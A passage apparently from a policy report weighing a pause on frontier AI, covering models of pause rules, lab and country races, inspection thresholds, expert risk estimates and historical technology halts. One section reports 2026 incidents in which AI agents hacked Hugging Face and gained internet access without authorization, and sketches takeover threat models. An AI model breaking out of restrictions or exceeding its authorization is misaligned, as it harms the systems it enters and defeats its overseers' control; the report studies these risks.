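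Under the strict rule, customers get no AI services for the first two and a half years and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. The five-year loss is that small only because computing power doubles every six months, so most of the value comes near the end. A halt to training that left existing models in use would disrupt businesses much less.

If the regulator can rule out that safety research is less productive than assumed, a milder rule is enough. Under this rule, the laboratories spend 7.5 months on safety research alone and then divide their chips among customers, safety and development. This reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent, although customers still lose about half of the value of the first two years. At the assumed productivity, it leaves a risk of 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the strict rule. Better evidence about safety research would allow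 the same protection with a much smaller loss of services.

Almost all of the important inputs, including the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year that a rival would need, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause. The figure for safety productivity comes from the project's guess that government limits on each company's risk would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that guess as if it described a 12-month pause and works out how productive research would have to be to produce that drop. He says his numbers are not estimates. The model is useful for showing how the promises depend on one another, but the drop from 75 to 8 percent is no evidence of what a real pause would do.

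Gan also assumes that knowledge from early models keeps protecting people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, the strict rule would require more productive safety research than he assumes. His results would then leave open whether another rule could still keep both promises.

### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan gives a simple test for a short pause. Let *m* be the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* the total hazard still ahead, and *w* the monthly hazard of keeping the current model. If development afterward follows its old course, a pause lowers the risk when

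*m* × *A* > *w*.

At the start of his scenario, *m* × *A* is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and *w* is only 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. With the usual level of safety research, a pause fails the test after about 16 months, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

If researchers learn nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds state risk. Likewise, if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down by cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the risk in the scenario by 5.4 percentage points.

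Growing computing power can reverse this result for a pause. Laboratories that stop for a year resume with four times as many chips, and if they use them all, they pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard, while the faster progress afterward removes 0.201. The risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent even though nobody has learned anything, and the final model arrives only about five months late. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk because the model in use during the pause is too dangerous. An early pause can also raise the risk if ζ is above 1, because the faster progress afterward then makes each step riskier.

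Two companion papers use the same scenario to examine other policies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves development at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models one that slows all laboratories without giving safety research a larger share of their chips. The table shows the remaining risk under each policy at the assumed safety productivity, except in the row where research achieves nothing.

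| What the laboratories do | Delay of the final model | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Develop at full speed | None | 75% |
| Pause for 12 months at the start, with safety research achieving nothing | About 5 months | 70% |
| Develop at full speed, with more safety research at customers' expense | None | 51% |
| Slow down, with the usual share for safety | 12 months | 47% |
| Pause for 12 months at the start and move research chips to safety | 12 months | 15% |
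| Follow the strict rule | 12 months | 2% |

A 12-month delay leaves a risk of 47 percent in one case and 2 percent in another. On these assumptions, a law that stopped training without providing for safety research would miss most of the possible benefit. Some of the benefit is available without any delay, which strengthens the case for funding safety research first.

### Rival laboratories

A laboratory that slows down may lose customers to a faster one. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence would make them worse off on average, because each would rather win than let another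 firm win. A rule that binds all the firms could therefore benefit them.

Gan's racing paper estimates how strong such incentives would have to be. In it, three laboratories each account for a third of the danger, and the first to finish has better odds of dominating the market. A laboratory that slows down bears the full cost of its delay but counts only a third of the added safety. It accepts another month of delay only if the month would lower the total hazard, were every laboratory to slow down equally, by at least

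*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from finishing a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule slowed everyone equally, nobody would lose ground, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

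In Gan's model, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a risk of 75 percent. Under a common rule chosen only to maximize their joint profits, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. But Gan set κ so that racing laboratories would choose the speed in the AI Futures Project's scenario. His result shows how large the commercial prize must be to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that real companies face one that large.

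According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Gan's model gives a slightly better result. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of the gain comes from the assumption that each laboratory contributes a third of the danger. If rivals hired the slower laboratory's staff and rented its chips, the gain would be smaller and might disappear.

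Safety requirements without a speed limit also help less than they seem to. In Gan's model, when every laboratory's safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the laboratories race harder in response, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. He applies this result to the voluntary accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

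### Rival countries

A common rule in one country doesn't bind companies in another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a foreign rival that is six months behind the leader and does half as much for safety. The rival would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely, because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader's advances and has less to learn from them as the gap closes.

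In this scenario, the global risk is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months and continue safety research, and to 29 percent if only the leader pauses. A country with a clear lead can therefore get most of the benefit of a one-year pause without an agreement. Pausing alone for longer lets the rival overtake it, but if both countries pause for two years, the risk falls to 7 percent.

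These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes development, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop dangerous AIs elsewhere. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79 percent, not 7 percent. The risk is higher because the less careful rival still has to go through the dangerous stage with too little safety knowledge.

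Domestic rules can even raise the global risk. One way to enforce a monthly cap on the hazard is to slow development whenever the hazard reaches the cap. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. Most of the slowing comes late, when models are very capable and the rival can catch up. A year-long pause at the start avoids this because the leader stops while the models are still fairly safe.

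Aschenbrenner dismissed an international safety treaty as "fanciful" in a 2024 passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes. Supporters of a treaty point out that bitter rivals have inspected each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Gan works out how good the inspections of an AI pause would have to be. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other waits. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both countries race. With a probability *q* of getting caught, cheating is worth

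1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*),

which is less than 2.5 once *q* is above 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of finding a secret project, but they must have that chance of finding it before it catches up with the leader. At the threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

A pause becomes harder to enforce over time because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can advance faster. The rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect cheating, and the more intensive inspections they need cost more. After about 19 months, preventing cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to about month 32, but if the cost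 doubles, the countries never agree. They also don't agree at the original cost if the rival has as many chips as the leader.

Gan invented the payoffs, so 19 months is not a forecast. When he replaces the milder risks with those of his own scenario, the agreement works only between about months 6 and 10. Before month 6, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather let the rival cheat than restart it, so a threat to restart would not deter cheating. He also leaves out the risk that inspections may reveal military secrets. The growth of computing power, however, is partly a policy choice. The proposal to stop making chips that can train frontier models would slow that growth as well as enforce the pause. This matters especially for Plan A, whose verified pause would last five years.

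### Other ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists a *compute overhang* among the ways a pause could backfire. In this scenario, chips pile up during the pause and allow a sudden burst of progress when it ends. The AI Futures Project also worries about computing power left unused under an international agreement. Supporters of a pause can reply that the agreement should limit chips too, or that laboratories should resume gradually. Under the strict rule in Gan's model, laboratories resume gradually because the additional chips go to safety research instead of faster development. That answers the objection as long as the restrictions hold after the pause. If they collapse all at once, perhaps because one country withdraws, the burst could happen before anyone is ready.

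A pause could also come too early, before researchers have models worth studying. Bostrom's advice to pause late depends on safety research becoming much faster once a very capable system exists. Gan tests a weaker version of this assumption, in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the course of development. A 12-month pause still works best at the start, because what researchers learn early protects people for longer. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best time to begin moves to month 9. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start, so pausing early is only slightly worse. A much larger jump in productivity, like the one Bostrom imagines, would favor waiting more strongly.

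Opponents also worry that a temporary pause would become permanent. This objection is serious even for someone who cares only about survival, because permanent stagnation makes a catastrophe certain eventually in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an agreement that ends after five years. In that time, its members would set up an organization to decide when the world is prepared for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The agreement would also let members withdraw, largely because a country outside it might develop frontier AI. An expiry date protects against a permanent ban better than a list of conditions does, because officials could always find that the world isn't prepared yet. But it also means the pause may end before the danger has fallen.

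A pause also prolongs other dangers that advanced AI might remove. Suppose nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats together carry an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, and a successful AI would end them immediately. A one-year pause then adds about 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. Supporters can accept that increase if the pause lowers the risk from AI by a full percentage point. If it lowers that risk by only 0.1 points, humanity is no safer and has lost a year of AI's other benefits.

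## How far can the probabilities of catastrophe be trusted?

A pause can lower the risk of catastrophe from AI by one percentage point only if the risk is at least that large to begin with. Opponents of a pause often call any figure for that risk speculative. This can mean that nothing like the catastrophe has ever happened, that nobody can measure how often it happens, or that nobody has shown the steps that would bring it about.

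Physicists expected a nuclear explosion to be possible before the first one in July 1945 because they understood the mechanism. Human extinction caused by AI also has no precedent, so no one can measure its frequency. But there can be evidence about how it could happen, and more of that evidence appeared in 2026.

History is little help in estimating the frequency of such catastrophes. Laplace's law of succession, an old rule for events that have never happened, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without one, but it doesn't specify what counts as a trial. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a naive use of the rule puts human extinction in the next century at around 1 percent at most. For example, a hundred centuries of survival give 1/102. But if the trials are launches of a superintelligence, *n* is zero and the probability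 is 1/2.

### Asking AI researchers

Most estimates therefore come from asking people. The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The researchers had all published at six leading AI venues. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

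The mean is so much higher because some respondents gave very high answers. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 50 percent. The median is 0.1 percent and the mean is 5.1 percent. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. His own best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent. The median better describes what a typical expert thinks. But if each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right, an expected-value calculation should use the mean, because most of the expected loss comes from the chance that the tenth expert is right.

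The answers also depend on the wording. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues found even larger effects when they asked about dates. Respondents expected an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their date for every *occupation* was 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. The general public is even more sensitive to wording, with a median estimate of existential risk of 5 percent under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another.

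The survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which appeared before the 2024 results. In the 2016 round, researchers' median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was also 5 percent. That agreement might reflect a settled opinion, or 5 percent may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out."

The estimates also depend on who answers. Before a Harvard event, the audience answered an adapted version of the extinction question, and the median was around 50 percent. People who worry about AI are presumably more likely to attend such an event, and they may also be more likely to answer surveys. Ignorance of AI safety could bias the results the other way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the field's central ideas. He divides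 the experts into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. An average across both camps may not match any expert's opinion.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to try to get better estimates. The 169 participants, who were experts and superforecasters, made forecasts, debated them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest.

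Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median probability given for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong.

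The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. It reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

More recent forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026, LEAP's forecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate for this century was 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

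| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
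| LEAP experts, 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

These estimates differ enough to change whether a pause is worthwhile. In the earlier example with 10 percent growth and a γ of 2, a one-year pause had to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is half of the total risk if the superforecasters are right, and about a sixteenth if the experts are right. If the skeptics in the group of 22 are right, even eliminating the risk would not justify a one-year pause.

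Some widely reported probabilities of catastrophe include disasters much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the 10 percent figure is not a chance of extinction.

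### How good are the forecasters?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July of that year. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that found the same pattern. The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

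Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so there is little reason to think the experts are more reliable about extinction. The typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Most importantly, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk.

The errors about AI progress still matter somewhat for estimating the danger. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent, but at 1 percent if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Experts put it at 2 percent, and at 6 percent on the same condition. So anyone who has become more confident that very capable AI is coming should probably raise their estimate of the risk, though the survey doesn't show whether to start from the superforecasters' estimate or the experts'.

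### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification." Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory predicts how AI developers, governments and future AI systems will behave. There are also no past cases to count, so the estimates rest on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether a person's judgment of such events is reliable.

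Even by waiting until 2100, we would learn little about which forecast to trust. Suppose we think the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are equally likely to be right. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it does, our confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50 percent to only 50.7 percent.

Dividing an estimate into steps makes it easier to examine, but the probability given to each step is still a judgment. Hadshar reports an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith of the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Carlsmith gave probabilities of 65 percent that people can build sufficiently capable systems, 80 percent that they will have strong incentives to deploy them, 40 percent that safe versions will be much harder to build, and 65 percent that some deployed systems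 will then seek power and do that much damage. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they give about 14 percent. Lowering every figure by ten points would reduce the result to 6 percent, and raising every figure by ten points would increase it to 25 percent.

Supporters of a pause reply that a government that rejects one because of its cost is acting as if the pause would lower the risk by less than the break-even amount (0.19 points in the example above), even if it makes no estimate.

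That reply shows that governments can't avoid taking a position, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. A government might also use a decision rule that needs no probabilities. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the estimates themselves in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that numbers, unlike vague warnings, let people see who predicts AI progress well. She is right about the next few years, and Narayanan seems to see some value in such forecasts too, since he coauthored the LEAP paper. But the tournament's results suggest that a good short-term record doesn't show whose estimates of extinction risk to believe.

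Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictive policies are likely to make existential risk worse. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that these policies would increase it. The same objection applies to supporters of a pause who are sure it would reduce the risk.

Unreliable estimates can still be good enough for some decisions. A measure that costs 1 percent of one year's American GDP is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of death by 0.0085 percentage points. Skeptics put the danger at 0.12 percent, so even by their estimate the measure would need to remove only about a fourteenth of it. The disagreement over probabilities matters much more for a pause that costs trillions.

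### When fear sets the number

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates of catastrophic AI risk can be too low or too high. When doctors test a new drug, they already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Analysts who rely on past disasters will miss anything new and underestimate the risk. But a frightening story can make a regulator overestimate it. In some economic models, the best pace of adoption is slower when the possible damage is larger, so an inflated estimate could cause a needless delay.

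One proposal for estimating these probabilities is modeled on terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one group would write similarly detailed accounts of catastrophes, including the points at which someone could have prevented them. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine the results, publish them and commission another scenario.

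The expected yearly loss from a catastrophe is its yearly frequency λ times its average damage ξ. An analyst who notices only a share π of the imagined dangers underestimates the loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. An analyst who notices only a fifth of such dangers will underestimate the expected annual loss by an average of $4 billion per danger.

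Carpenter and colleagues use the term "red line event" for a scenario whose expected loss would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. An inflated estimate is most dangerous early on, when there are few others to balance it. Suppose a typical scenario has an expected loss of $10 billion, the regulator intervenes when the average across scenarios exceeds $30 billion, and panic raises the estimate for one scenario to $100 billion. The regulator would intervene if there were two scenarios, since the average would be $55 billion, but not if there were ten, since it would be $19 billion. Independent underwriters can help because they have no stake in the inflated scenario and may give it a very low probability.

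Separating the two groups is sensible, but the benefit depends on how well underwriters judge large disasters. In the part of the model where they correct the panic, their errors are assumed to shrink as the imagined disaster gets bigger. The opposite seems just as plausible, because insurers have experience with fires and hurricanes but none with human extinction. Cool-headed outsiders can also be too skeptical, as the superforecasters were about the mathematics Olympiad. Since the imagined disaster never happens, nobody finds out whether the underwriters were right. The method looks more useful for judging the risk of a cyberattack on a power grid than the risk of extinction.

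Carpenter and colleagues take no position on whether the people who fear a catastrophe are right. Their main mathematical result is that analysts who ignore imagined disasters underestimate the risk. Citing the paper only as a warning against panic leaves out this result.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and the one that gained internet access in September were AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and they acted without authorization.

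Theories of AI catastrophe usually include a step in which an AI system gets around its restrictions and acts against people's wishes in the real world, and that step now has a precedent. In the 2022 tournament, one argument against high risk was that AI systems won't have ill intent. The incidents weaken that argument, because a system can break into a company while carrying out a task, without any ill intent.

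Extinction requires much more. The system would have to keep control after people noticed, acquire the means to kill billions, and then reach everyone else. In 2026, people noticed, and OpenAI stopped training and repaired its security. Skeptics in the tournament had argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, partly because millions of people live in remote places, and the incidents do not show otherwise. The worried participants replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once.

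The evidence about weapons is also incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2022 report that the MegaSyn model had produced designs for toxic compounds, including the nerve agent VX. Designing a poison is much easier than making and spreading it. They also cite a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which a language model made little difference to teams' plans for biological attacks. That result offers limited reassurance because today's models are far more capable.

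The more surprising the incidents were, the more they should change someone's estimate. Suppose such break-ins are twice as likely in a world where AI will eventually cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. A person who began at 5 percent should move to 9.5 percent, and one who began at 0.38 percent should move to about 0.76 percent. Both become more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than ten. Someone who always expected powerful software to break out of a badly configured test has little reason to change their estimate.

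Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller harms. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62 percent. Some forecasters expected such warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. On that view, the break-ins might make extinction less likely, provided governments respond.

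### The benefits are speculative too

Many of the promised benefits would fail the same test. No country has ever grown by 30 percent a year for decades, and nobody has stopped human aging, so there is no record of how often AI brings about either. The mechanisms are plausible but unproven, since such growth requires AI that can do nearly all research and production, and stopping aging requires treatments that nobody has designed.

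The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports LEAP forecasts of AI's benefits from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. On the same condition, the median expert had already given a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity this century. Someone who counts losing the chance of explosive growth as a cost of pausing can't reject the chance of catastrophe merely because it comes from a survey, since the growth forecast does too.

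The median health forecasts also fall far short of an end to aging. Experts expect American life expectancy to rise from 79 years now to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and to 95 if it is rapid. They also expect rapid progress to prevent more than a million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050. These would be large gains, but ten extra years is far less than the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's models. In his simplest model, a launch that raised people's remaining years from 40 to 50 would be worth a risk of at most 20 percent, instead of 97 percent. Opponents of a pause can reply that the experts may be underestimating AI again, but in the same surveys the experts also forecast more danger if progress is faster.

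Opponents of a pause have a stronger case if both sides count only effects with a track record. Technology has raised incomes and lengthened lives for generations, and the best-measured harms from AI are much smaller so far. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and only part of that involved AI. One extra percentage point of US economic growth would be worth about $300 billion in its first year. However, the AI benefits with the best evidence come from models that people already use. A halt to training would delay the benefits of future models, which so far are only forecasts.

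## What did earlier pauses on technologies cost and prevent?

Forecasts about AI are hard to check, but people have halted other technologies, and economists could measure the costs of some of those halts. The five cases here differ in how much stopped and for how long.

| Technology | What people feared | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Bacteria that spread cancer or resist antibiotics | Two kinds of experiment, by voluntary agreement | July 1974 to February 1975 |
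| Nuclear power in Japan | Another accident like Fukushima | Every reactor, by May 2012 | Lasting restarts began in August 2015 |
| Golden Rice in India | Harm from genetically modified crops | Growing and selling it | Since the early 2000s |
| Making viruses more dangerous for research | A pandemic started by an accident or an attack | New US government funding | October 2014 to December 2017 |
| Thalidomide in the United States | Nerve damage and other side effects | Sale of the drug | September 1960 to March 1962, when the company gave up |

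### Seven months without certain experiments

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he held off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone such experiments and any that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

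About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits.

The moratorium itself probably did little harm. Human insulin, the first drug made with the technique, won American approval in 1982. Even if the moratorium delayed it by the full seven months, people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. The rules that followed were more disruptive. In 1978 a Harvard group had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory to get strict enough containment. Genentech, a young company working with a chemically made gene, faced lighter rules and produced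 human insulin first.

The moratorium probably didn't prevent a disaster either. American government scientists reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Nobody knew this in 1974, though, and the scientists did the experiment under the strictest containment. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later considered it a mistake, while Berg thought it had won the public's trust.

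Berg also doubted that anyone could easily repeat Asilomar. He wrote in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked at public institutions, while many of their successors worked for companies. The AI laboratories' pauses of 2026 show that companies can stop their own work for a while, but their competitors had no part in deciding when that work resumed. Secrecy was a problem even in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while setting up Biopreparat, a secret program that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

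### Deaths from saving electricity

Nuclear power supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. As the reactors closed, power companies burned more fossil fuel and electricity prices rose. The increases varied by region, up to 38 percent, because some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these differences to examine whether people died because they could no longer afford enough heating. It measured how much deadlier very cold weather became as prices rose, and estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of the country's population.

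A study of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. An official count put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232, and radiation had killed few people, if any. The conclusion is often quoted, but it doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing other reactors could only prevent later accidents, and the study doesn't estimate how many. The evacuation deaths also resulted partly from caution, since many frail people died from the move itself. When the study appeared in a journal in 2021, its abstract no longer mentioned the comparison.

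Besides the rise in prices, the government asked people to save electricity, with targets of up to 15 percent in the regions shortest of power. It recommended setting air conditioners at 28°C and using fans instead where possible. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different targets and found that extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher, particularly in summer. It estimates that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year.

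The two studies seem to disagree, because Neidell and colleagues found no effect of prices on deaths in hot weather. In reply, He and Tanaka say that prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and that most of it came from public appeals and social pressure. If so, the totals are compatible. Neidell and colleagues' figure of 1,280 scales up to roughly 1,200 deaths a year nationwide, and 10 to 30 percent of He and Tanaka's 7,710 is about 770 to 2,300. The match may be partly luck, since Neidell and colleagues find the deaths in winter and He and Tanaka find them mostly in summer.

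If the shutdown caused 7,710 deaths a year, it saved lives overall only if it prevented about six accidents as deadly as Fukushima every year. If it caused 1,200, it had to prevent about one a year. Japan had had one such accident in 45 years of commercial nuclear power. Judged by deaths alone, closing every reactor for years looks like a serious mistake, even allowing for large errors in both studies.

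The main argument on the other side is that Fukushima could have been much worse. During the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometers away, including Tokyo. An average based on past accidents leaves out that possibility. The death toll also depended on how the government handled the electricity shortage. Average air conditioner settings in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. An energy-saving campaign that exempted elderly people on the hottest days might have led to far fewer deaths.

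Japan's nuclear shutdown is most relevant to a ban on using AI, because it removed a source of electricity that people needed that same summer. A halt to training would still let people use the models they already have.

### The dispute over Golden Rice

Developers genetically modified Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life in roughly a decade because the rice was delayed. A guest article at Scientific American, *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, gave the figure as 1,424,000 since 2002 and blamed campaigners against genetic modification.

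The estimate assumes that farmers could have been growing the rice since 2002. To explain why a government would turn down such large benefits, Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that India must have seen approval as costing at least $199 million a year. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power. But the calculation can't show why India delayed, because the result would be the same whether the government was afraid of Greenpeace or waiting for better seed.

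There is evidence that the seed wasn't ready. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers didn't publish one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. If we start counting in 2005 instead of 2002, the number of lost years falls by more than a quarter. In 2017 Indian breeders reported that crossing one of the improved versions into a popular local variety produced stunted plants. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that such breeding problems, not activists, had kept the rice out of farmers' fields.

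Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors of golden rice, blames the opposition almost entirely for the delay. Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity* criticizes Greenpeace for calling the rice a "failure" because it had had no effect after almost 20 years, when Greenpeace helped to cause the delay. Wesseler also blames the Indian government for refusing to admit the rice, according to Resource's *Ban on gmos has a high price* (2015). Wesseler and Zilberman's reply to critics, *Golden Rice* (2016), maintains that "misguided regulations" caused the loss of millions of years of healthy life.

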